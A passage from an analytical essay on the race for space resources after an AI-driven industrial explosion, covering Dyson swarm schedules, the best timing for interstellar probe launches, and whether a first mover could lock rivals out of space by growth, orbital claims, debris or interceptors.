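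To show the stakes of the second contest, Stone writes that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. This doesn't match the Sun's output. A thousandth of that output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is about 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 20 billion times the energy people use. If the panels turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would supply about 4 billion times human use. The figure of 700 million would be right only if they converted about 3.5%. Stone's argument still holds, because on any of these figures the owner of a small part of a swarm would have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth uses.

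He also says that 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way to a complete one, and this claim holds up better. Growing from 0.1% to a complete swarm takes ten doublings. If each doubling takes equally long, the claim is true as long as reaching 0.1% took at least forty doublings, which it would for any swarm that began with less than about 350 gigawatts.

One published design aims for more than 0.1% of the Sun's output. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* proposes 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars and launched into orbit by electromagnetic accelerators, and gives their yield as 0.74 to 2.77%. At Mars's distance from the Sun, even the lower figure would require each satellite to catch the light falling on nearly 900,000 square kilometres, about the area of Pakistan. Because the number of satellites and the yield are hard to reconcile, the design is weak evidence that a swarm of this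 size is feasible.

Stone thinks that whoever controls the Sun's energy also controls who can leave for the stars. He imagines two actors around 2040, an "interstellar conqueror" who sends a craft straight to Alpha Centauri and a "Sun stealer" who first builds a swarm around the Sun. Without a swarm, the conqueror could push a light sail with lasers on the ground or in Earth orbit, and use lasers again to slow it down at the far end. The Sun stealer could block the beam, and if it did so late in the journey, the craft could not brake and would fly past its target. A rocket needs no beam because it carries its own fuel, but Stone says it would be extremely hard to get the journey much below a century. By the time it arrived, the Sun stealer could have sent out many faster probes.

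This is a good argument that a swarm makes interstellar travel cheaper and faster. It's a less convincing argument that the owner could stop everyone else from leaving. The owner would have to notice each departing spacecraft, be willing to attack it and have weapons that work over enormous distances. A commenter on Stone's post doubts that one actor could dominate permanently, because sending power and data between planets is difficult and radiation constantly damages equipment. Stone himself says he would be scared if he controlled a swarm with human-level AI while somebody on Earth had superintelligence.

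It is also uncertain how much of the Sun an actor would need for the last contest, the race for other stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* warns that in a free-for-all, rivals could waste a star's energy on pushing more and more probes closer to the speed of light. But it calls the scale of this waste "pretty unclear", since nobody knows how quickly anyone could harvest most of a star's energy. If harvesting is slow, a small swarm that is ready early could be more useful in that race than a complete one that comes later.

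## How soon probes could leave for other stars

How soon anyone could use the Sun's energy to launch probes depends mostly on how fast solar collectors can multiply. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out one schedule in detail in *Eternity in six hours*. Self-replicating machinery would take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm of solar collectors, which would power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy.

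The two Oxford researchers wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens if intelligent life is common. This only required showing that such an expansion is possible, and they didn't forecast when it might begin. They treated AI and self-replicating machines as plausible within the next few thousand years.

### Taking Mercury apart

The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mass drivers, electromagnetic launchers that throw material off the planet. Factories in orbit make the material into solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury so the mass drivers can launch more.

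Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight hitting the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power. A tenth of that power goes to lifting material, and the rest goes to refining and losses. They also assume that half of the planet's material is good enough for collectors, and that it takes five years to make a collector and put it in the right orbit.

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. The last material would still need five years of processing, so the full swarm would be ready after about 36 years.

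The swarm can double much faster than once every five years because each collector can lift the material for many more while the next ones are under construction. In five years, a square kilometre of collectors near Mercury would lift enough material for nearly 700 more square kilometres. The swarm would double about every eight months and would need about 55 doublings to grow from one square kilometre to full size.

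Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and whatever else the mission needs. Armstrong and Sandberg put its mass at 30 grams, including its AI. They point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Fixed launchers in the solar system accelerate the probe, so it only has to carry fuel for braking. That fuel still makes up nearly all the weight of the heavier probes.

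| How the probe brakes | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Energy for all launches, in joules | Time with a full swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours |
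| No rocket; the expansion of the universe slows it | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes |

The energy totals assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99% of light speed, where a collision with a speck of dust could destroy a probe. The totals also depend heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. With a 500-tonne replicator, a size taken from a cautious 1980 design, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan.

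An actor that only wanted to reach nearby stars wouldn't need to finish the swarm. Allowing for losses in the launcher, launching one 15-tonne fusion probe would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, or three years of the world's present energy supply. Solar collectors near Mercury with a total area slightly smaller than Australia could provide that much energy every day. They would make up less than a billionth of a full swarm, and an actor that started with one square kilometre of collectors could build them in 23 doublings. An asteroid three or four kilometres wide would contain enough material, so the actor wouldn't need to dismantle Mercury.

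### How much the schedule could change

Small changes in the assumptions move the date by decades. If collectors took one year to build instead of five, the same feedback loop would complete the swarm in about 11 years. Because the growth is exponential, losing nine-tenths of the power available for lifting would lengthen the schedule by only roughly 60%.

The timeline is sensitive to how quickly factories can copy themselves. A million-tonne factory would need about 48 doublings to match Mercury's mass. That would take 48 years at one doubling a year, four years at one a month, and just over two years at one every sixteen days, the doubling time Binder calculated for his fast-growing power system on Earth. These figures assume that shortages of rare materials or of chips from Earth never delay the copying.

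Stone expected a full swarm to take more than 20 years but less than 60. When a commenter, kokotajlod, asked what justified either limit, Stone said the range was his own judgement. That range would correspond to doubling times of five to fifteen months for the million-tonne factory. Nobody has built such a factory, so there is little evidence for any particular figure, inside that range or outside it.

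Heat is a serious problem for the faster schedules, as the essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* argues in criticising Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the job took four years and also released just a tenth of that amount as heat on the ground, the surface would have to reach about 4,000°C to radiate the heat away. Iron boils at about 2,900°C. With monthly doublings, half the planet would have to be removed in the last month, and the surface would be hotter than the Sun's.

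If the bare surface stayed at a more manageable 730°C, the same job would take around 1,300 years. Large radiators could shorten this, but they would have to be built too. Asteroids avoid most of the problem because lifting material off them takes very little energy. The objection is therefore a strong one against dismantling Mercury quickly, but much weaker against building a small swarm that could launch the first probes.

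Some older estimates are far longer. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a report on a search for alien megastructures, estimates that building a Dyson sphere would probably take much longer than a thousand years, and compares the work to building cathedrals and the Great Wall of China. But it assumes a sphere with the mass of Jupiter, about 6,000 times the mass of Mercury. The estimate is a reasonable warning about very heavy structures, but it is little guide to how long self-replicating machines would take to make thin mirrors.

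AI could bring the launch forward by shortening the research that has to happen before construction can start, and the industrial explosion that Forethought describes could shorten the construction itself. AI could also run the probe's mine and factory, which has to be done on board because a question sent home from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would take more than eight years to get an answer.

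But AI can't speed up a full test flight. At 20% of light speed, a probe would need about 21 years to reach Alpha Centauri, and its report would take another four to come back. An actor in a hurry would have to rely on shorter tests in the solar system, or send many different designs and hope that one works.

### Leaving without a swarm

A government or company could try to skip the swarm and launch a small probe with power from Earth. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, illustrates this with the Three Gorges Dam in China, which can produce 22.5 gigawatts, more than any other power plant. If all of that power went into a one-kilogram probe for 100 seconds, with no losses, the probe would reach 0.7% of light speed and take about 600 years to get to Alpha Centauri. A ten-gram probe would reach 7.1% and arrive in about 60 years, but it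 would fly past unless it had a way to brake.

Rockets can't easily reach such speeds because they have to carry fuel to push their own fuel, so the launch mass rises exponentially with the total change in speed. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion engine, a 30-gram replicator needs a launch mass of about 20 kilograms if the rocket is only used to brake from half the speed of light, and about 14 tonnes if it also has to accelerate to that speed. With fission, the launch mass is 31 tonnes for braking alone and 32 million tonnes for both.

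A slower rocket would be much lighter. At a tenth of light speed, a fission rocket carrying the same replicator could speed up and brake with a launch mass of under five kilograms, and it would reach Alpha Centauri in 43 years. Such a small launch might give someone an early lead, but only if somebody can build a 30-gram machine that can build an industry from an asteroid's material. Even then, a rival that spent ten years building a small swarm and then launched at 80% of light speed would arrive first, after about 15 years in total.

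### When a later probe arrives first

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this problem an "incentive trap", in which civilisations may keep putting off a voyage because they expect faster ships to overtake it. He showed that if speeds grow at a steady rate, there is a best time to leave. A ship that leaves then will overtake any that left earlier and won't be caught by any that leave later.

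If a trip would take *T* years with today's technology, and attainable speed doubles every *h* years, then somebody who waits *t* years arrives after

*t* + *T* ÷ 2^(*t*/*h*) years.

Heller works through an example with a 100-year trip and speeds that double every 15 years:

| Years of waiting | Length of the trip | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 50 | 65 |
| 33 | 22 | 55 |
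| 45 | 12.5 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 6 | 66 |

A probe would arrive soonest if it left after a 33-year wait. After that, waiting another year shortens the trip by less than a year. Waiting brings the arrival forward as long as the trip would take more than *h* ÷ ln 2 years, where *h* is the number of years achievable speed takes to double. Here that is about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, Heller finds that waiting stops helping once probes can reach 19.6% of light speed, accounting for the light-speed limit.

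The dates depend on a growth rate that nobody can know. Heller got a rate of 4.72% a year by drawing a line between the speeds of an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 space probe. Kennedy assumed 1.4%, and calculated that the quickest way to reach Barnard's Star, six light years away, would take 712 years, including the wait before launch. Heller says to treat such numbers with reservation.

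AI could make the growth much faster for a while, which would shorten the wait. Suppose a probe built with present technology would take 100 years to reach Alpha Centauri, and probe speeds double every year until they approach the speed of light. A probe would then arrive soonest, in year ten, if it left after about five years. Kennedy thought a leap in technology large enough to justify waiting was unlikely, but an intelligence explosion would be an obvious candidate.

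The calculation removes the reason for rivals to launch at the first opportunity, because a side that goes too early loses the star to a side that waits for the best date. Both still have reason to hurry with everything that makes a fast launch possible, above all the swarm and the launchers. An early probe may also be worth sending as insurance in case progress stalls, if it costs little. Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's suggestion that a civilisation could make several launches and early travellers might find others already there to welcome them, though travellers from a rival power might not be welcome.

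The speed of light eventually brings the rush back. Once a probe can travel at a given speed, the most that any later probe can gain is the difference between its travel time and that of light. Waiting longer than that can't pay, however good the technology becomes. Leaving out the expansion of the universe, the longest wait that could ever pay is:

| Speed already available | Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years | A star 1,000 light years away | A galaxy a billion light years away |
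|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of light speed | 17 years | 4,000 years | 4 billion years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 1,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 80% | 13 months | 250 years | 250 million years |
| 99% | 16 days | 10 years | 10 million years |

Rivals who can launch at 99% of light speed have strong reason to hurry to Alpha Centauri, but could still reasonably spend thousands of years improving a probe for a distant galaxy. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that over a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth a year's wait. For the farthest targets, rivals would have reason to rush again only when none of them could improve their probes further. A patient actor would lose little by waiting, as long as nobody else got there first.

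Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology is fully mature. The side with the most resources would then win, because it could send equally heavy probes to the same places a little faster. The weaker side can foresee this, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

The weaker side could also send fewer, faster probes to just a few targets. The stronger side could match them if it knew which targets to defend, so secrecy matters here too.

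### How much a civilisation would burn for speed

Hanson worried that colonists in a hurry would use up much of what they found. Sandberg tests this for a civilisation that can convert mass completely into energy, which is far beyond anything possible today. If it makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes, converts the rest into energy to launch them, and sends them all at the same speed, that speed is √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Converting half the mass gives 87% of light speed, and converting nine-tenths gives 99.5%.

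Sandberg also considers a fleet whose probes all arrive on the same date, with those bound for the nearest destinations travelling slowly and those bound for the farthest travelling close to light speed. This plan uses about 27% of the mass for probes and burns the other 73%.

That is 73% of only what the civilisation sets aside for expansion, which could be very little. Sending a one-tonne probe at 96% of light speed to each of ten billion stars would use up the mass of a rocky asteroid about three kilometres wide. Sandberg concludes that the resources needed for speed are very small compared with what the probes can reach.

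Interstellar gas and dust also limit how fast probes can travel. At 87% of light speed, each square metre of a probe's front would receive about 46 kilowatts of radiation from the thin gas between stars. Dust is even more dangerous for small probes. Heavier shields help, but a probe carrying them needs more fuel to brake at its destination.

Hanson and Sandberg reach different conclusions partly because they picture different journeys. Hanson's colonists make short hops from star to star, so selection for speed can act over many generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes go straight to distant galaxies and spread from there, which allows only two or three generations.

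In *Relativistic Colonization*, a post inspired by their plan, much of the waste returns because probes gather matter and build copies of themselves without stopping. To bring matter up to their own speed, they have to throw other matter backwards, and latecomers would find that matter hard to use. Competition for first access could then turn a large share of the reachable resources into exhaust.

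A commenter objects that going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little gain. It takes about 3.5 times the energy and shortens the journey by less than 1%. Over a billion light years, though, the higher speed saves nine million years, so the objection is much stronger for nearby stars than for distant galaxies. The bigger doubt is whether a probe could scoop up matter at such speeds without losing more than it gained.

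A group that launches later can sometimes arrive first. Sandberg imagines two groups racing to a place 200 light years away. The richer one leaves at once at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer one could reach only 55%, so it first collects resources from nearby space, then launches much faster probes and arrives after 214 years. This works if the collecting takes between 7 and 40 years.

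But Sandberg's model spreads resources evenly through space. In reality, a probe travelling at 55% of light speed would take almost eight years to reach the nearest star, and Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that it would take about 40 years to put a new star's resources to use. On that estimate, the poorer group would lose this race, though the strategy could still work over much longer distances. The richer group could also copy the strategy.

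Sandberg's reassuring result about waste has an important exception for close rivals. If both sides can already launch at the highest safe speed, neither can win by going faster, but each can send more probes in the hope that one gets through while the other side's fail. That could use up any amount of resources. Sandberg also assumes that whoever arrives first keeps what it claims, because a defender could destroy the resources before an invader got any use from them. If that threat failed, arriving early would be worth much less.

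## Whether a first mover's lead would last

A first mover in space could gain an advantage over latecomers in four ways. Its machinery would have more time to grow, and it could occupy places that others need, use force to stop others from following, and set rules that latecomers have to accept.

RAND, an American research institute, advises military planners that the value of moving first in space depends on the kind of move, how long it lasts, what the mover wants and how adversaries see it. A summary of its work, New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* (2023), describes measuring the advantage by comparing what an actor could expect from moving first with what it could expect from waiting. By that measure, a first move with serious drawbacks can still be worth making, because waiting might let a rival make it instead. The summary also warns that the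 advantage of investing first can fade as adversaries adapt.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose two powers each start with one factory that can copy itself, and the leader's factory starts *L* years before the follower's. Both stocks of machinery double every *T* years. By the time the follower starts, the leader has gone through *L*/*T* doublings, so it has

*r* = 2^(*L*/*T*)

times as much machinery. Both sides then grow at the same rate, so this *lead ratio* stays the same. If both take material from the asteroid belt in proportion to their machinery until nothing is left, the follower ends up with 1/(1 + *r*) of the belt.

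| Doubling time | Follower's share after a three-month lead | After a one-year lead | After a five-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 11% | 0.02% | Nothing |
| One year | 46% | 33% | 3% |
| Five years | 49% | 47% | 33% |

In one case, the follower would get nothing because the first mover's 1,000-tonne factory, doubling every month, would use up the whole asteroid belt in 51 months, before the follower started.

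Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, gives the example of a state whose machinery doubles 12 times in a year, leaving it with 4,096 times as much. He suggests that by the time a rival one year behind had the technology, the first mover's robots might already be on the Moon and all the asteroids. Reaching all the asteroids would take longer. Astronomers have catalogued more than a million, so a state that began with one factory would need about twenty doublings to put a factory on each. It could do so within a year only if it began with several hundred factories and travel took no time.

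Occupying the belt would still be much quicker than using it up. After twenty doublings, a million small factories would have used less than a billionth of the belt's material. If other powers treated each asteroid with a factory on it as taken, they would run out of unclaimed asteroids about 31 doublings before the material was used up.

A follower with 0.02% of the Sun's output would still have about five billion times the energy that humanity uses now, so its people could be extremely rich. But they would have little chance of defending themselves if a leader with 4,096 times as much energy turned hostile.

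A first mover's lead in space is the time between when its factory starts working and when a rival's does, which may differ from the gap between their AI systems. A country whose AI is six months behind could still get its factory running first if it has better rockets or tests its mining robots sooner.

### When the two sides grow at different rates

The formula's most important assumption is that both sides grow equally fast. Suppose the leader has a one-year head start and doubles every twelve months, but the follower copies the leader's designs, avoids its mistakes and doubles every ten months. The follower catches up five years after it starts. If both begin with a 1,000-tonne factory and keep growing until the belt is used up, the follower ends up with more than 99% of it.

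If there are fifty doublings to come, a small difference in growth rate matters more than a year's head start. That difference could favour the leader as easily as the follower. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) lists more chances to iterate, space robotics, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth among a first mover's advantages. If the leader learns faster from its own machines than the follower learns by watching them, the follower's share shrinks towards zero.

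Stolen technology would shorten the lead. If spies reduced a one-year gap to three months, a follower whose capacity doubled every month would get 11% of the asteroid belt instead of 0.02%. The spies could copy designs and software, but the follower would still have to build the factories and rockets.

Trade could help the follower even more. If the leader sold the follower a tenth of its machinery, and both stocks then grew at the same rate, the follower would keep about a tenth of the total. The follower would need to offer something in return, such as chips, launch sites or a promise not to fight. A leader that wanted to dominate might refuse any offer.

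The lead ratio also changes if growth slows down or speeds up as the stock gets larger. A simple way to describe this is

d*S*/d*t* = *kS*^*a*,

where *S* is the stock of machinery and *k* sets the overall pace. If *a* = 1, the growth is exponential and the lead ratio stays constant. If *a* is less than 1, the leader reaches the slower stage first and the follower gains on it. With *a* = ½, a stock that begins very small grows with the square of time. Ten years after the leader started, a one-year lead would then leave it with only (10/9)², or about 1.23, times the follower's stock, so the follower would have 45% of the total.

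Growth in space might well slow like this if every new robot needed chips from Earth. But if *a* is more than 1, growth speeds up as the stock gets larger, and the leader pulls further ahead.

### The cost of catching up

In Stone's example, a rival that starts four years late has to spend 80 times as much to catch up, so a $500 million project becomes a $40 billion one. An 80-fold increase in four years implies that machinery doubles about every 7.6 months, which is faster than the doubling every year or two that has decent support for automated factories on Earth. If machinery doubled once a year, the rival would have to spend 16 times as much, or $8 billion. If it doubled every month, the multiple would be about 280 trillion, and the rival couldn't catch up by spending more.

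Several governments could afford $40 billion. But at the pace in Stone's example, the price would be about $3.2 trillion after eight years and about $256 trillion after twelve, more than the world now produces in a year. A follower can therefore recover from a late start only if the delay is no more than a few years.

The follower would also have to get all that equipment into space. If the original factory weighed 1,000 tonnes, the leader would have needed about seven Starship flights to lift it to low Earth orbit. A follower sending 80 times as much would need about 550. The follower can't buy those flights at any price if the only company with enough rockets belongs to the leader's side.

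An advantage in rockets matters most if growth in space is slow. Forethought suggests that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. If everyone sent seed factories in proportion to launch capacity, the United States would start 6.6 doublings ahead of the rest of the world combined. That is a head start of over six and a half years if machinery doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month.

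It is less clear how long the American lead in rockets will last. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* puts the chance that China overtakes the United States in annual launches by 2030 at about 20%, and higher by 2034 if American progress stalls. This forecast counts launches, but the total mass they carry is what matters for moving factories. RAND also finds that the United States has a larger lead in putting several satellites on one rocket than in launch frequency.

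### Growing in secret

Other countries can respond to a first mover only if they notice what it is doing. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* lists several ways to get ahead in space. One is to build slowly and stealthily with existing space assets until the project reaches a critical mass. Another is to make an investment so large that no other country would consider it.

Secrecy would probably work only at the start. A square kilometre of solar collectors has about the same cross-section as an asteroid 1.1 kilometres wide, and astronomers routinely find much smaller asteroids near Earth. A new object of that size would attract attention, even though the collector area would still have to double 58 times to form a full Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun. Collectors would be easier to hide in the asteroid belt, where small objects are harder to see from Earth.

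Slow growth also makes a head start much less valuable. If a country works secretly for six years and doubles its machinery every two years to avoid attention, it gains an eightfold lead. Doubling every year in the open would have given it a 64-fold lead if nobody responded.

The purpose of a project is easier to hide than the project itself. A company could say truthfully that its robots are mining metal for sale, and a rival government would have to guess whether the company also planned to fill the belt with factories. By the time the answer was clear, the company might be several doublings ahead. How much the delay mattered would again depend on the growth rate. A year of uncertainty would put the rival one doubling behind if machinery doubles yearly, and twelve behind if it doubles monthly.

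### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought has argued that one country might become dominant by growing faster than everyone else, without conquering anybody. According to a commenter's summary of the argument on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, if growth keeps accelerating, a country that starts with more than half of the world's resources and doesn't trade will gain a growing share of world output.

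Growth could accelerate because a larger economy can pay for more research, and each invention then makes the whole economy more productive. In the formula above, this means *a* is more than 1. Suppose *a* = 2, so that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose also that one country starts with 60% of world output, and that the other countries pool their research and act as one economy.

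| Leader's output | Output of everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 480 | 96 | 83% |
| 960 | 107 | 90% |

The country never has to attack others or stop them from growing, but it does have to keep its inventions from them. If rivals could copy those inventions, both sides would benefit from the same research and their growth rates would converge. The argument also assumes the leader doesn't trade, because trade would tend to help the smaller side more. Each side would gain access to what the other can make, and the larger economy makes more.

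If the other countries start with more than half of world output and share their inventions, the same arithmetic favors them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it would first have to increase its share greatly. AI might make that possible, since output would depend more on computing power than on the number of workers. Avi Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead. That comparison leaves out the rest of the world, and China could build more chips.

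The same commenter couldn't tell whether anything specific to settling the solar system adds to this advantage. Settling space would probably add room to grow. On Earth, heat and a shortage of land would eventually slow the leader down and let others catch up. If the leader could expand into space and others couldn't, it would keep growing after they had stopped.

### Taking the best places

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse's *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026) is the most detailed study of how a first mover might keep others out of space. They distinguish *soft lock-out*, in which the first mover takes scarce assets that others can't easily replace, from *hard lock-out*, in which it uses force to keep others from reaching space. As far as they know, nobody had estimated the cost of such a strategy before.

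Forethought mainly considers two forms of soft lock-out, filling the most useful bands of orbit with data centres and claiming the best sites on the Moon. Orbital data centres are attractive because they can get almost constant sunlight in the dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which stays close to the line between day and night. Forethought notes that Google has chosen this orbit for its planned satellites.

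Stone and colleagues estimate that soft lock-out could add $49 billion to $73 billion, or 5 to 7%, to the roughly $1 trillion cost of a presence in space. They call this increase small given the stakes. SpaceX alone raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in 2026, according to the version of the article in Forethought's newsletter.

The extra cost looks even smaller when measured as a delay. A follower whose capital doubles every year would need only about five weeks to grow by another 7%, and one whose capital doubles every month would need three days. A latecomer can also accept a worse orbit and carry batteries for the periods of darkness. Soft lock-out could still hurt a small country or company that can't raise the extra money, but it wouldn't stop a major power.

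These estimates concern orbits around Earth and sites on the Moon, but most of the material that could support rapid growth is farther away. If a first mover left one small factory on each asteroid, it would be using the same strategy on a much larger scale, and its rivals would have nowhere comparable to go. This would work only if those rivals accepted that a small factory gives its owner the whole asteroid.

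### Setting the rules

A first mover might also shape how everyone else operates. *Space Race in the 21st Century*, from the American advocacy institute SCSP, argues that whoever first builds permanent infrastructure on the Moon will set the norms for everyone else. It warns that American companies might have to work with Chinese technical standards, operating norms and access arrangements.

This advantage is strongest where newcomers need to use something the first mover built. If China ran the only fuel depot at the Moon's south pole, visiting spacecraft would need Chinese fuel connectors and China's permission to dock, but a self-sufficient factory on an asteroid would need neither.

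Rules can also bind the country that writes them. If the first mover claims a two-kilometre safety zone around its lunar base, it will find it harder to object when a rival claims the same zone around the next good site. A first mover that expects to be overtaken may therefore want fair rules. SCSP itself expects American influence to erode gradually if China builds faster, and says leadership in space has to be continuously earned. A newcomer with a much larger presence could probably replace the rules, so the advantage of writing them depends on keeping a lead in growth.

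### Whether debris could close the way out

Filling Earth's orbits with wreckage looks like the cheapest way to keep others from leaving. Even if nobody tried this, an accident could start *Kessler syndrome*, in which collisions create fragments that cause more collisions. In *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse considers Kessler syndrome more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep ignoring disposal rules and methods for avoiding or removing debris don't improve much.

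But a rocket on its way out spends only about eight minutes in the dangerous region, while a satellite stays there for years. Moorhouse estimates the expected number of fatal hits per launch by multiplying a rate of about 10⁻¹¹ hits per square metre per second by a rocket area of 100 square metres and a crossing time of 500 seconds. This gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in two million launches.

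He then considers a bad case in which debris makes the crossing 500,000 times more dangerous. Each rocket would suffer an average of 0.25 fatal hits, so its chance of getting through would be e^(−0.25), or about 78%. An operator would have to launch about 1.28 rockets for every one that gets through, which raises the cost by about 28%. A follower whose capital doubles every year would need about four more months to cover that increase.

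Moorhouse is more concerned about an attacker deliberately putting huge amounts of debris into orbit, especially one that already had a self-sustaining presence beyond Earth. Even then, he thinks shielding could make it very difficult to stop launches. The attacker would also have to keep replacing debris as it fell back into the atmosphere, and couldn't easily do any of this quickly or in secret. The model is simple and treats the debris as evenly spread, but its bad case uses pessimistic assumptions about how much debris there would be.

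Debris would do far more harm to satellites, including those that warn of missile attacks and check whether countries comply with arms control agreements. Concern for reputation hasn't always stopped countries from creating debris. In *The tragedy of the orbital commons*, Salter (2026) recalls writing in 2016 that the damage to a country's reputation made deliberate destruction of spacecraft unlikely enough to ignore in most circumstances. In 2021, Russia blew up one of its own satellites and scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments.

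### Using force to keep rivals on the ground

Every space programme begins with launches from Earth, so a country that could stop those launches could keep its rivals out of space. Stone and colleagues consider doing this with *space-based interceptors*, satellites that can destroy a rocket as it climbs. They estimate that such a system would cost a first mover $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford that. It is already pursuing Golden Dome, a missile defence system with an estimated cost of about $1.2 trillion over the same period, which Stone and colleagues describe as similarly capable.

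*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, traces the idea of shooting down missiles from orbit to an Air Force programme of 1961. It also says Golden Dome is more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, a design from President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The order that created Golden Dome calls for large numbers of interceptors that can hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning.

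In an earlier analysis, FPRI (2025) argues that cheaper launches have made space-based missile defence more feasible than ever, but warns that China is investing in anti-satellite weapons and other ways to defeat such a system.

Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, are much more sceptical. They report that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years without demonstrating that any system could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack, which could involve hundreds or thousands of missiles and accompanying decoys. More than a year after Golden Dome was announced, its details were still largely secret. The programme's leaders now say they will focus first on smaller threats, such as an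 attack by an emerging missile state.

Lamb and Grego make a strong case that a missile shield would be unreliable, but an unreliable blockade of space launches could still slow a rival. If a defence stops 90 of 100 nuclear warheads, the other ten can still destroy cities, whereas stopping 90 of 100 cargo rockets makes each delivery ten times as expensive for the rival and sets it back by more than three doublings. But a blockade has to work for years, while a missile defence might have to work for only an hour. Self-replicating machinery also makes leaks more serious, since one factory that gets through can start to multiply.

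In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States has "on-orbit space control ...". Salter quotes a military statement that American means could disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's capabilities. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) point out in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* that Meink wouldn't say what kind of weapons they are or how many the country has. The announcement is therefore no evidence that these weapons can stop a launch.

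Gilbert and colleagues argue that the advantage in orbit will depend less on a surprise attack than on an industry that can keep launching through a long fight. A blockade would be that kind of fight. The rival could try to overwhelm the interceptors, destroy them or threaten war on Earth, and the first mover would have to keep replacing its losses while AI improved both sides' weapons. The cost estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites, but a rival in the middle of an industrial explosion could build many more.

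How long the blockade would need to hold depends on how fast the rival grows on Earth. Space now accounts for about 0.6% of the world economy. Suppose the leader's industry in space starts at 1% of the size of the rival's industry on Earth and doubles every year.

| Growth of the rival's industry on Earth | Time until the leader's space industry is as large |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years |
| Doubles every two years | 13 years |
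| Doubles every year until Earth is full, after about 8.5 doublings | 15 years |

In the last case, the rival's industry would grow to more than 300 times its present size before levelling off. The first mover would need interceptors that could contain a country with hundreds of times today's capacity to build rockets and weapons. If the first mover's space industry still needed chips from Earth, it would also have to protect those supplies for as long as the blockade lasted.

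A rival facing permanent exclusion might also decide to fight before the blockade was complete. According to Forethought, Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to lock others out but not use it. Even an unused system could frighten other powers, because they might see no difference between interceptors for missile defence and those for a blockade.

Stone and colleagues estimate about a 5% chance that hard lock-out gives a first mover a decisive strategic advantage. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space, helped a little by lock-out, gives the first mover a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still close. In the remaining 10%, power in space reflects power on Earth.

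These are the authors' judgements about events that have no close precedent. The 5% leaves out other ways in which expansion into space could make one power dominant, which they consider plausible but don't assess. A follower can recover from a large lead only if it responds in time. At one doubling a year, it could wait four years and still catch up by investing 16 times the original amount, but at one doubling a month, it would need to invest that much after four months.

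## How patience and the desire for resources shape the race

An actor that could gain a large and lasting lead in space has no reason to hurry if it has little use for what it would gain. Whether governments or AI systems want the resources of space depends on several preferences that can vary independently. *Time preference* is how much less an actor values a benefit because it comes later. *Diminishing returns* mean that each extra unit of resources is worth less to the actor than the one before. An actor may also care who else holds resources, because it fears those actors or wants to outrank them.

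A government that plans for centuries might need only a few asteroids, while an impatient company might want as many as it can mine by next year. The company would be more likely to start a rush.

### Discounting, growth and distance

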